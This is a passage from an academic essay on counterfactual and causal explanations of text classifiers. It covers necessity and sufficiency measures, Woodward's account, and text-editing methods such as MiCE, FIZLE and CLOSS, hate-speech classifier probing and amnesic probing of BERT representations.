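Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock include normality in the definition of cause. They rank situations by how normal they are, and something counts as a cause only if the outcome would be different without it in a situation at least as normal as what happened. A dropped cigarette can count as a cause of a barn fire because a barn without one is more normal than a barn with one, but oxygen can't because a barn without oxygen is very abnormal. The ranking has to come from outside the causal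 model's equations.

A sound definition can still give a bad explanation if the comparison is poorly chosen. Chockler and Halpern discuss a classifier that looks for brain tumours in scans. Nearly all scans in the general population are clear, so almost any pixel from a clear scan seems sufficient for the label "no tumour". Changing that pixel and a few others could make the scan show a tumour, so the pixel also meets the necessity condition. They recommend comparing with scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring near certainty. The explanation then has to cover the likely tumour sites, much as a radiologist's would.

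### Necessary and sufficient for what?

In logic, if x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that this does not hold for causes. Oxygen is a necessary cause of a fire, but the fire is not a sufficient cause of oxygen.

They define two probabilities over a chosen set of inputs. The probability of sufficiency is P(outcome | factor), the share of inputs with the factor that have the outcome. Their probability of necessity is P(factor | outcome), the share of inputs with the outcome that have the factor. Pearl's probability of necessity is a different quantity, and a made-up example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the toy classifier labels 40 out of 100 reviews as negative. Ten of those 40 contain "bland", and in eight of those ten it is the only word from the list.

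| Measure for "bland" and a negative label | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (Watson and colleagues) | 10 of the 10 reviews with "bland" are negative | 1 |
| Necessity (Watson and colleagues) | 10 of the 40 negative reviews contain "bland" | 0.25 |
| Necessity (Pearl) | 8 of the 10 reviews with "bland" would be positive without it | 0.8 |

On Watson and colleagues' measure, "bland" is largely unnecessary because most negative reviews got their label from other words. On Pearl's measure, it is usually necessary because few of the reviews that contain it would have been labelled negative without it. In this example, one can calculate the first measure by counting labels, without any counterfactual. But that measure describes negative reviews in general, and someone who wants to know about one review will usually need Pearl's. Watson and colleagues can express Pearl's quantity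 in their own framework as the degree to which the factor's absence is sufficient for the other outcome.

They also tested a neural network trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It wrongly labelled "read book forget movie" positive. To find out why, they replaced words with the neutral word "plate". Together, "read", "forget" and "movie" were sufficient for the positive label, and replacing any one of them changed the label to negative. Each word was therefore necessary, though none was sufficient alone.

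The network correctly labelled another text, "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched", negative. Either "choose" or "even" was enough for the negative label when placeholders replaced all the other words. Yet replacing only "choose" with a placeholder turned the label positive, although "even" was still there. Whether "even" was sufficient therefore depended on the words around it, so a claim that a word is sufficient means little unless we know which texts it covers.

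Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, use "sufficient" for something else again, namely features that would be enough to produce a different label. They start from nine axioms, which are properties one might want from a method of counterfactual explanation, and prove which combinations are possible. The axioms single out five types of explanation:

| Type of reason | Definition | Does one always exist? |
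|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Any input that lacks part of it gets a different label | No |
| Sceptical necessary | Part of this input, and replacing all of that part changes the label whatever the new values are | No |
| Global sufficient | Any input that contains it gets a different label | Yes |
| Sceptical sufficient | As above, and it has nothing in common with this input | No |
| Credulous sufficient | New values that change the label of this particular input | Yes |

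They prove that no method can have three properties that many people would want together: always returning an explanation, building it only from features that the input actually has, and guaranteeing that changing those features will change the label. Review A illustrates this if we treat a text as a row of slots, each of which can hold any word. Replacing "bland" with "dirty" keeps the label negative, and whichever other slots we choose, we can put "dirty" in one of them too, so review A has no sceptical necessary reason. If we instead record only whether each listed word is present or absent, "bland" is a sceptical necessary reason, because the only alternative to its presence is its absence. On this description, review B's sceptical necessary reason is the pair of words, which matches the later Halpern–Pearl result.

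Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods return credulous sufficient reasons, such as "tasty" in place of "bland". A reason of this type always exists if the classifier uses at least two labels. But this type is the least informative, since the same new word may occur in other texts that keep the original label. Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people better because these reasons are short and cover many possible changes at once, but they infer this from general findings about human preferences and did not test it on anyone.

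They also say that counterfactuals answer "why not?" questions, while "why?" questions are answered by the factors that led to the decision. "Because her income is $20,000" explains why Alice didn't get a loan, and "she would have got it with $35,000" tells her what would have changed the decision. This division conflicts with the strong version of the claim, that the two questions mean the same thing. But it is mostly a choice of terms, because citing Alice's income would have been a mistake if it had made no difference to any decision.

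### Laws, shadows and proofs

Other why questions seem to have answers that aren't causes. In Hempel and Oppenheim's covering-law model, to explain something is to derive it from a general law. We can easily explain review B's label this way, without asking what would have happened if the word "bland" were absent: every review that contains "bland" gets a negative label, and review B contains "bland", so it gets a negative label.

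Some derivations explain nothing. If a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, the laws of optics imply that its shadow on level ground is 10 metres long. This explains the shadow's length. We can also derive the pole's height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres high. The two cases differ under intervention, because cutting the pole in half would shorten the shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on it wouldn't change the pole. The flagpole is therefore a counterexample to the covering-law model and supports a counterfactual one.

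Covering laws can also contain irrelevant details. All salt that a magician has put a spell on dissolves in water, but the spell doesn't explain why the salt dissolves. One could insist on the shortest law that entails the result, which removes the spell without mentioning interventions. But this doesn't help with the flagpole, because deriving its height from its shadow is just as short as deriving the shadow from the height.

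Mathematical explanations are more difficult for Pearl's side. Suppose a developer wants a classifier to label a review negative if it contains exactly one of two words. Her program gives each word a weight, adds the weights of the words present to a constant b, and outputs "negative" if the total is above zero. However long she trains it, it gets some reviews wrong. Why? The weights v and w would have to satisfy four conditions:

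- b ≤ 0, for a review with neither word;
- b + v > 0 and b + w > 0, for reviews with one of them;
- b + v + w ≤ 0, for a review with both.

Adding the two middle conditions gives 2b + v + w > 0. Adding the other two gives 2b + v + w ≤ 0, which is a contradiction, so no such weights exist.

This is a complete answer to her question. We can say that the program would have worked if she had chosen a more complex design, which is an ordinary counterfactual. But we can't sensibly ask what would have happened if the four conditions had been consistent, because they could not have been. On Stalnaker and Lewis's accounts, any counterfactual that starts from an impossibility is automatically true, so "if they had been consistent, she would have succeeded" and "if they had been consistent, she would have failed" are both true.

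### Purposes and histories

Someone who asks why the toy program checks for "bland" may want to know the purpose of the check. The answer "to find complaints" names a result that comes after the check and may never happen. It still explains the check, because the developer had that aim before she wrote the program and would have left the word out if she had wanted something else. In a story van Fraassen told, the owner of a tower chose its height so that its shadow would reach a certain terrace. The shadow does help explain the height in that case, because the owner's aim for the shadow affected how high he built. Explanations that cite purposes of this kind are therefore consistent with a counterfactual account.

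With a trained classifier, nobody put "bland" on a list. A developer might say that the classifier treats the word as negative because most of the training reviews containing it were negative. This explanation also implies a counterfactual, about how the classifier would have turned out with different training data. Testing it requires retraining the classifier, which takes far more computation than changing a word in a review. Overdetermination also recurs on a larger scale. If thousands of negative training reviews contained "bland", removing any one of them would probably change nothing, although together they led the classifier to treat the word as negative.

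An answer may instead describe the mechanism. The program that stops early read "The food was", reached "bland", found it on the list and returned "negative". Hall argues that there are two concepts of causation, dependence and production, and that Suzy's throw produced the shattering even though the shattering did not depend on it. On this view, we can explain review B's label by tracing what the program did, and "rude" is irrelevant because the program stopped before reaching it. This is probably the best candidate for a non-counterfactual answer about a classifier. But the program also read "food" on the way, and we can't learn from a bare record of its steps that reading "food" had no bearing on the label. For that we need the rule, from which we can also work out what the program would have done with other words.

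### When both cases are real

The philosopher Dennis Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" means the same as "Why P and not Q?", so contrastive questions are nothing special. Miller replies that the contrast changes what counts as an answer, and gives an example like Lipton's, about a program that identifies small animals from their features. In his simplified table, bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. Someone who knows only that the animal in a picture has four wings can explain why the program labelled it a bee rather than a fly, but can't give the full cause of the label, which also involves the legs and eyes.

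Miller then separates two questions that both involve a contrast. In "Why P rather than Q?", Q did not happen, whereas in "Why P here but Q there?", both happened, in different cases. Someone might ask the second question about why the program labelled one picture a bee and another a fly, or why a classifier gives the same review a different label after an update. In the update example, the answer has to cite a change in the classifier.

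Miller's formal treatment suggests that contrastive questions about two real cases still involve counterfactuals, even though nobody has to imagine anything to ask them. He defines an answer as the differences between the causes of the two outcomes. He proves that if the first case had the second case's values for all of these differences, it would have the second case's outcome, and vice versa. So a complete answer about the bee and the fly implies that the program would have labelled the first picture a fly if the animal had had two wings and no stinger.

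The proof is not independent evidence, because Miller builds his definition on Halpern and Pearl's, which is already counterfactual. But a simple example also shows the need for counterfactuals. Review A is negative and "The food was tasty and the waiter was kind" is positive. The first text has "bland" and "but" where the second has "tasty" and "and". Only one of these actual differences explains the labels, and we can't tell which by comparing the texts unless we also know the rule or swap the words and run the program again.

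### Woodward's reply

The philosopher James Woodward gives a general reply to cases like these in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He holds that a good explanation lets us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. It cites a factor and a relationship that would still hold under at least some interventions on that factor, so we can work out how the outcome would have changed.

This requirement is weaker than the but-for test. The toy classifier's rule and the two words in review B together meet it, because we can work out from them what would happen if either word or both were removed. By this standard, "Because it contains 'bland'" is true but incomplete, since it would mislead someone who didn't know about "rude". The account also handles the flagpole correctly, and it excludes the spell on the salt because the salt would have dissolved anyway. It covers the developer's purposes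 and the training data in the same way. Even the mechanism of the program that stops early supports counterfactuals, although they are about changes to the program's internal steps. For example, if a fault had made it skip "bland", it would have gone on to find "rude".

Woodward's reply therefore seems right for questions about why a classifier gave a particular label, and it supports the weak version of the claim. That support depends partly on treating knowledge of the rule as counterfactual information, which makes it hard to see what could count against the weak version in these cases. Woodward's account doesn't support the strong version, because he sets a standard for good explanations and doesn't claim that "why?" means "what would have been different?"

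It is least convincing for mathematics. Woodward considers the claim that planetary orbits are stable because space has three dimensions. Nobody could intervene on the number of dimensions, but he allows that the explanation may still show what would have been different if there had been more. Physicists can calculate how orbits would behave in four dimensions. There is no similar calculation for the developer's four conditions. We can vary the design of her program and learn which designs would have worked, but this one fails because of a contradiction that would remain whatever else had been different.

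## Experiments that edit the text

In a counterfactual probe, researchers change a text, run the classifier again and compare the labels. If the label is different, the changed text is a counterfactual edit. With the toy classifier, we could see which words to change by reading its word list. When a classifier has no readable rule, researchers have to pick a few edits from an enormous number, and their choice affects what they can conclude.

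### The nearest input with a different output

Many current methods descend from a 2017 proposal by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. They suggested explaining an automated decision, such as a refused loan, by finding the smallest change to the person's details that would have led to a different decision. The philosopher Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, sets out their formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

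arg min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the changed input, f(x′) is the model's output for it, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first term is large when the changed input misses the wanted output, and raising λ makes a miss more costly. The second term is the distance between the two inputs:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

The sum runs over the features k, such as income and savings. MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how far the feature typically lies from its median in the data.

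In Baron's example, Sara earns 60,000, has savings of 20,000 and doesn't get a loan. Another 4,000 of either income or savings would have got her the loan. Suppose incomes are typically 10,000 from the median income, and savings are typically 2,000 from the median savings. The extra income then counts as a distance of 0.4 and the extra savings as a distance of 2, so the formula selects the change in income.

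This is hard to apply to text. No number separates "bland" from "tasty", and a word can't be increased the way an income can. It also isn't clear what a single feature is. Income is in the same column for every applicant, but the fourth word of a review may be "bland" in one text and "waiter" in another, and inserting a word shifts all the later ones. Researchers often use the Levenshtein distance instead, which is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. By that measure, replacing "kind" with "friendly" is as large a change as replacing it with "rude".

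Text also allows far more possible edits. Review A ("The food was bland but the waiter was kind") has nine words. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about 180,000 ways to replace one of them and over 14 billion ways to replace two. A search can change a number gradually from 60,000 to 64,000, but it can't change "bland" gradually to "tasty" while keeping the text readable.

### Four ways to edit a text

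The simplest method is to delete words until the label changes. David Martens and Foster Provost proposed this in 2014 for document classifiers. They looked for a set of words that changes the label only when all of them are removed. The search first deletes each word alone. If no single deletion changes the label, it keeps the one that most lowered the classifier's score for the original label and deletes further words. For review A the result is "bland", and for review B ("The food was bland and the waiter was rude") it is the pair "bland" and "rude". But deletion can't explain a label that depends on what a text lacks. "The food was tasty and the waiter was kind" is positive because it contains none of the three listed words, so deleting words can't make it negative.

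A second way is to mask some words and have a language model fill the gaps with words that suit a different label. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, train a language model called the editor to do this. Their method, MiCE, works as follows:

1. Find the words in each training text that most affect the classifier's score for its label. The method uses gradients, which measure how much the score would respond to a slight change in a word's numerical representation.
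2. Mask between 20% and 55% of the text, starting with those words, put the label in front, and train the editor to restore what is missing.
3. To explain a new prediction, mask the influential words, put the other label in front, and have the editor write 15 versions.
4. Run the classifier on the versions and keep the most promising ones. Vary the share of masked words to find a small edit that works, and stop after three rounds if none does.

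Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on classifiers built from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. It changed the label of every film review in their sample while altering about 17% to 19% of the words. On a multiple-choice reading test, it changed between 91% and 95% of the answers and altered about a third of the words. Without the training in step 2, the editor still changed the labels of 99.5% of the film reviews, but it altered 36% of the words. The persistent search could therefore change nearly every label without that training, which mostly made the edits smaller.

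MiCE needs a contrast case because its editor changes the text to produce a particular label. Ross and colleagues illustrate why the contrast matters with the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?" The answer is "the drawer". The relevant detail is "not in use" if we ask why the answer isn't "on the bed", and "clean" if we ask why it isn't "in the laundry hamper". In their experiments, they used the label the classifier had ranked second as the target.

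The third way is controlled rewriting, in which the user specifies a kind of change instead of a label. Wu and colleagues (2021) built Polyjuice by training GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences paired with altered versions. A user supplies a sentence and a code such as "negation", and Polyjuice rewrites the sentence accordingly. It doesn't use the classifier, so the label may or may not change.

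The fourth way is to prompt a separate, general-purpose language model to write the edit. FIZLE, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), has two versions. The "naive" version simply asks for a counterfactual, and the "guided" version first asks for the important words and then for a small change to some of them. (Asking a model to edit a text in order to explain its own prediction is a different experiment.)

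### How often the edits work

*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares five methods on a classifier built from BERT, a 2018 language model. The methods are Polyjuice, the two versions of FIZLE, HotFlip and CLOSS. HotFlip and CLOSS both use the classifier's gradients to choose replacement words, but HotFlip considers any word in the vocabulary, while CLOSS considers only words that are plausible in that position according to a language model.

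The experiments used 1,000 texts from each of two datasets. In the first, the classifier classifies a sentence about a film as positive or negative. In the second, it predicts whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The table shows how many edits changed the label, how similar the edited texts were to the originals (1 means identical), and the edited texts' median perplexity, which is lower for text that is more probable according to a language model.

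| Method | Film reviews: labels changed | Similarity | Perplexity | Questions: labels changed | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, naive | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

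CLOSS changed nearly every label, but its text was less natural than text from methods where a language model writes the whole edit. On the question dataset, both versions of FIZLE changed far fewer labels than on the film reviews, while Polyjuice changed few labels on either. McAleese and Keane suggest that one can't always tell which words affect a classifier's label without using its gradients.

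The table counts an edit as a failure if the label stays the same, but such an edit may be as informative about the classifier as a success. If a language model rewrites a sentence so that it no longer answers the question, and the classifier still labels it an answer, the classifier is probably relying on something other than the meaning. A method that searches until the label changes and reports only the last edit leaves out this evidence.

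These scores are a poor guide to what prompting can do today, because FIZLE used GPT-4-Turbo and much stronger language models have appeared since. But even if newer models write better edits, that wouldn't settle which edit to prefer. Writing about counterfactual methods in general, Stefanowski (2026) says in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* that there is still no single best one, and that even very similar methods can produce very different counterfactuals.

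### Necessary words and sufficient words

Instead of looking for one good edit, researchers can make many and count the results. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) did this for hate speech classifiers in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. They argue that calling a word "important" is ambiguous, because it may mean that the label changes if we change the word, or that the label stays the same as long as we keep it.

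Their example is "I hate women". A perfect hate-speech classifier should treat "women" as necessary, because hate speech must target a protected group and "I hate oranges" doesn't. But it should not treat "women" as sufficient, since merely mentioning women isn't hateful.

They define both properties over texts c near the original text. Suppose word i of the original is a, the label is y, and a′ and y′ are another word and the other label:

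- Necessity = P(f(c with word i set to a′) = y′ | c_i = a, f(c) = y)
- Sufficiency = P(f(c with word i set to a) = y | c_i = a′, f(c) = y′)

Necessity is the chance that replacing a word changes the label, and sufficiency is the chance that inserting it produces the label. These measures are similar to Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, with neighbouring texts in place of the uncertain background conditions.

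Calculating these exactly for every word would take too long, so Balkır and colleagues use an approximation. To estimate the necessity of "women", they mask it, often along with other words, and refill the gaps. They then count how often the label changes, giving more weight to versions with fewer replacements. To estimate sufficiency, they keep "women", mask some of the other words, and count how often the text stays hateful. They use about 100 versions per word on average. The approximation is also less strict than the but-for test. In review B, some versions that mask "bland" would mask "rude" too, so "bland" would get partial credit.

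An ordinary language model given the name of a group that people often abuse online may fill the gaps around it with more abuse. The classifier would then rightly label the result hateful, and the name would look sufficient even if the classifier had responded only to the new abuse. Balkır and colleagues therefore trained their refilling model only on texts from Twitter, Reddit, Wikipedia discussions and news comments that people had labelled neutral. Its versions of "I hate women" included "I hate crying" and "I hate surprises".

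Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers, two on each of three datasets. One of each pair learned from labels for hate speech and the other from labels for abuse in general, which need not target a protected group. The test sentences came from HateCheck, a collection of short sentences that expose particular weaknesses in hate-speech classifiers. The researchers measured necessity and sufficiency on openly hateful sentences about women and Muslims, then checked how often the same classifiers wrongly flagged neutral or friendly sentences, such as "I love Muslims".

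| Training data | Sufficiency of "women" | False alarms, women | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | False alarms, Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

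Five of the six classifiers treated "Muslims" as far more sufficient than "women", and those five also raised far more false alarms about Muslims. If we sort all twelve pairs of figures by sufficiency, the false alarm rate falls only once as sufficiency rises, from 42% to 36%. It is impressive that scores from hateful texts indicated what the classifiers would do with harmless ones. The sample is small, though, with six classifiers, two groups and 90 harmless sentences.

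The results for necessity are more mixed. Balkır and colleagues expected the names of groups to be less necessary for the classifiers that had learned to detect abuse in general. This held in five of six comparisons. For example, the necessity of "women" was 0.82 for the Founta hate classifier and 0.54 for the Founta abuse classifier. The exception was "women" in the Davidson data, where necessity rose from 0.58 to 0.82.

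They also expected classifiers with low necessity scores to flag abuse that isn't aimed at a protected group. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest scores, and it flagged 72% of the insults to individuals and 37% of the complaints about objects. The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest scores and flagged none of either kind. But an abuse classifier should flag insults to individuals, so only the flagged complaints about objects are clear mistakes. The relationship also doesn't hold between these extremes, where the Davidson and Vidgen abuse classifiers had almost identical scores but flagged 28% and 61% of the insults to individuals.

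For comparison, Balkır and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that give each word a single importance score. LIME fits a simple formula to the classifier's outputs on random variations of the text, and SHAP is based on Shapley values. SHAP gave "Muslims" nearly the same score for the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37), though their false alarm rates were 78% and 22%. The sufficiency scores, 0.82 and 0.41, reflect that difference. LIME gave "Muslims" a score near zero for the Davidson hate classifier, which raised false alarms on 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims.

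Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, similarly criticized importance scores for tables of income and credit data. They tested each of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest. To test necessity, they let a search change only that feature and checked whether it could find an input with a different output. To test sufficiency, they held that feature fixed and let the search change everything else.

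In a German credit dataset with 20 features, changing only one of the top three features produced under half of the requested counterfactuals, and often under 30%. Changing the features outside the top three produced nearly all of them. Holding a top feature fixed rarely stopped the search from finding a counterfactual, so the feature's measured sufficiency was close to zero. The top features did better in a dataset where one feature was a loan grade that summarised the applicant's credit history.

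The low sufficiency scores partly reflect a strict test. Mothilal and Tan search for any combination of the other features that changes the output, and with 19 features to adjust, they will usually find one. Balkır and colleagues replace the other words at random, drawing on neutral text, and count how often the label stays the same. A word could easily pass this test and fail the stricter one. Mothilal and Tan's results still count against reading a high importance score as an answer to either counterfactual question.

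### Unnatural texts and mixed changes

Deleting "bland" from review A leaves "The food was but the waiter was kind". The broken grammar doesn't affect the toy classifier, which only checks for listed words. But a trained classifier has probably seen few sentences like that, and its label may change because the sentence is odd rather than because "bland" is gone. The counterfactual about the deletion would still be true, but we would learn little from it about how the classifier treats ordinary reviews.

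Replacing a word with BERT's mask symbol has a similar problem. BERT's original training included this symbol, but the further training that turns BERT into a classifier normally does not. Filling the gap with a predicted word helps, unless the prediction restores the original word and so makes it look unimportant. Balkır and colleagues cite a finding that BERT predicts the original word about half the time. Their own replacements were more varied but less fluent, especially when there were several gaps. With every solution, the result depends partly on the program that writes the replacements. An advantage of Balkır and colleagues' method is that users can read the edited texts and judge for themselves.

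A natural edit may still change several things at once. In one of Ross and colleagues' examples from the reading test, Mark jokingly thanks his friend George for "two trips" in his plane, meaning his first and his last. The classifier wrongly answered that Mark had gone up twice. MiCE replaced "two trips" with "tricks", removed the phrase from George's reply too, and reworded the last line, and the answer changed to "only once". Ross and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have trouble with non-literal language, but it may instead have reacted to the word "two". The edit doesn't show which explanation is right.

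We can often separate the effects of the changes in an edit by undoing them in different combinations. An edit with five changes has only 32 combinations to run. But this works only for changes to separate words. Replacing "bland" with "disgusting" alters both the opinion and its strength, and we can't undo one without the other. To test the effect of a concept, such as the writer's view of the service, researchers have to hold the other concepts fixed, which a word-level search isn't designed to do.

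### Too many edits, and edits that are tricks

Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with edits that people had written for the same 76 film reviews. The two sets of edits were similar in size, but on average MiCE changed only 30% of the words that people had changed. Some difference is expected, because people were trying to reverse the review's meaning, while MiCE is designed to reverse the classifier's label. But both sets of edits changed the label, so an explanation that presents only one of them as the reason for the label is incomplete.

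Having several answers isn't always a problem. Any successful replacement edit to review A has to change "bland", whether the new word is "tasty", "hot" or "fine", so all of these edits identify the same important word. When edits to different places work, the classifier may be relying on several things, and a user might want to see more than one. Stefanowski describes a system that collects counterfactuals from several methods, removes any that another beats on every criterion, and picks a compromise from the rest. But the criteria are properties such as closeness to the original and plausibility, and a good score on them doesn't show that an edit involves the features that led to the original label.

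Some edits may change a classifier's answer only because they exploit a flaw in the classifier. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer, and HotFlip began as a method for making such examples. Ross and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples from explanatory edits, which don't have to make the classifier wrong, though the same edit can be both.

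In a review that praised a film's acting and characters, MiCE changed the final rating from "7/10" to "4/10", which was enough for the classifier to label the review negative. Most readers would probably call that label a mistake, because the rest of the review was still full of praise. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 reviews with very small edits. They found that MiCE removed high ratings and inserted low ones unusually often when the target label was negative, and did the reverse when it was positive. The classifier seemed to rely heavily on the numerical ratings.

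An edit can change the label by triggering a flaw that had nothing to do with the original label. Suppose a bug makes the toy classifier output "positive" whenever a text contains the string "zxq". Review A would then have been positive if it had contained "zxq", and adding that string is a single change, as near by Levenshtein distance as replacing "bland". Yet nobody would say that review A is negative because it lacks "zxq", just as nobody blames the Queen for the milk that went off. This counterfactual, too, is true but doesn't answer the why question, and distance alone won't exclude it. Unlike "zxq", the film ratings were in the original reviews, where we can test their effect in other ways.

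### When nobody can find the nearest edit

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, January 2026) reviews how hard it is to find the smallest change that alters a model's output. Finding this change is easy for decision trees and for the simplest networks, which add up weighted inputs. For ReLU networks, a standard type of neural network, the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a reasonable time as the network grows, and most computer scientists think none exists. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the current output is probably harder still.

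Artelt and colleagues prove that finding an edit that is nearly the smallest can also be hard. For networks with yes-or-no inputs and a single hidden layer, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best value of Wachter and colleagues' formula, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution. They prove the same for two other types of model.

These results describe the worst case, and the models in the review don't include transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models. Artelt and colleagues also say that an explanation needn't be the best one to be useful. Checking whether a given edit changes the label takes only one run of the classifier, and testing the deletion of each word in a 230-word film review takes only 230. In practice, the difficulty is showing that no smaller edit exists. Ross and colleagues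 acknowledge that they can't guarantee this for MiCE, or even guarantee that no part of an edit would have been enough. MiCE needed about 15 seconds to edit an average film review, and testing every combination of changes would have taken far longer.

### Do the nearest edits identify causes?

Baron asks whether counterfactuals like those of Wachter and colleagues tell people what caused a model's output. He uses Woodward's definition, under which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while the other variables stay fixed. If changing Sara's income alone would get her the loan, her income was a cause of the refusal. If the nearest counterfactual changes several features, Baron treats the group as one variable, so the group is a cause and each feature is part of that cause. He concludes that the method always provides some genuine causal information.

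Baron argues that a counterfactual explanation can't guarantee complete information, because it reports only the nearest changes. Suppose a change to feature 1 would alter the output, and so would a larger change to feature 2. Both features are causes, but only the first appears in the explanation. Baron imagines a dishonest bank that defines distance so that any change of race counts as further away than a change of income. Race would then never appear in an explanation, even if it had caused a refusal. He therefore recommends giving people two lists, one of all the causes and one of practical changes they could make.

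Both conclusions are harder to accept when the input is text. If features are grouped, an edit that isn't minimal can make a word that had no effect count as part of the cause. Changing review A to "The meal was tasty but the waiter was kind" gives a positive label, so on Baron's account the pair "food" and "bland" caused the negative label, even though "food" had no effect. An exact search would avoid this edit because replacing "bland" alone is a smaller change, but practical searches don't always remove superfluous changes.

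The complete list has the opposite problem. In "The food was tasty and the waiter was kind", replacing any word with "dirty" makes the label negative, so if each position in the text is a variable, every word is a cause of the positive label, including "the". Recording only whether each listed word is present avoids this, but with a trained classifier nobody knows in advance which words to record.

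### What a changed label establishes

If a deterministic classifier gives two texts different labels, something in the difference between them affected the label. If they differ by only one word, changing that word changed the label, though this shows only the effect of that replacement in that context. The result doesn't depend on which explanation people find convincing. If the label stays the same, that is weaker evidence that the word was irrelevant, because another word may have been enough to keep the label, as in review B.

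Like Amgoud and Cooper, Stefanowski distinguishes why a model made a decision from what would need to change for it to make a different one, and says that counterfactuals answer the second question. Balkır and colleagues' scores for two sentences show how an answer to the second question can fail to answer the first. Their Founta hate classifier labelled both "These women disgust me so much" and "These Muslims disgust me so much" hateful. Replacing the group's name nearly always changed the label, with a necessity of 0.99 for "women" and 1 for "Muslims". Someone who saw only those edits would give the same explanation for both sentences.

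The other scores suggest different explanations for the two sentences. "Disgust" had a necessity of 0.96 in the sentence about women but only 0.2 in the sentence about Muslims, and the sufficiency of the group's name was 0.3 for "women" and 1 for "Muslims". The classifier seems to have needed both the target and the hostility in the first sentence, but only the word "Muslims" in the second. "Because it mentions Muslims" is therefore a good answer for the second sentence, while "because it mentions women" is at best a partial answer for the first. This difference only shows up with further edits that keep the group's name and change the rest of the sentence, which are also counterfactual probes. This counts against treating a why question as a request for the nearest edit, but it supports the weak version of the claim, since the better answer came from more counterfactual information.

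## Experiments that change the classifier's internal representation

Researchers can test a concept's effect on a classifier by editing the text only if someone can write the edited version. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) give the example of an opinion piece about a speech by Donald Trump. Suppose a classifier labels it negative, and we want to know whether the cause was the politician or adjectives such as "petty" and "vindictive". Deleting the adjectives is easy. But nobody can swap Trump for another president and leave the rest unchanged, because the piece also describes Nancy Pelosi ripping up her copy of his speech. Deleting his name wouldn't be enough either, because a classifier could probably still identify him from the rest of the text.

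Researchers therefore sometimes change the classifier's representation of the text instead of the text itself. In the standard version of BERT, this representation is a list of 768 numbers. The researchers then run the rest of the classifier on the changed list.

### Present but unused

To look for a concept in a representation, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the representation's numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the main classifier may not use it. Suppose the toy classifier first recorded whether a review contains "bland", "rude", "dirty" and "kind", and then output "negative" if any of the first three was present. A probe could detect "kind" perfectly, although that word never affects the label.

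Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove the property and see whether the model's predictions get worse. They studied BERT's original task, which is predicting words, and grammatical properties such as part of speech. Their method uses linear classifiers, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property. Its weights pick out one or more directions in the space of representations.
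2. Project the representations so that they no longer vary along those directions.
3. Repeat with a new classifier until it does hardly better than always guessing the most common value.
4. Pass the projected representations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

Removing any information might make BERT's predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict.

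| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removing random directions | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
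| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

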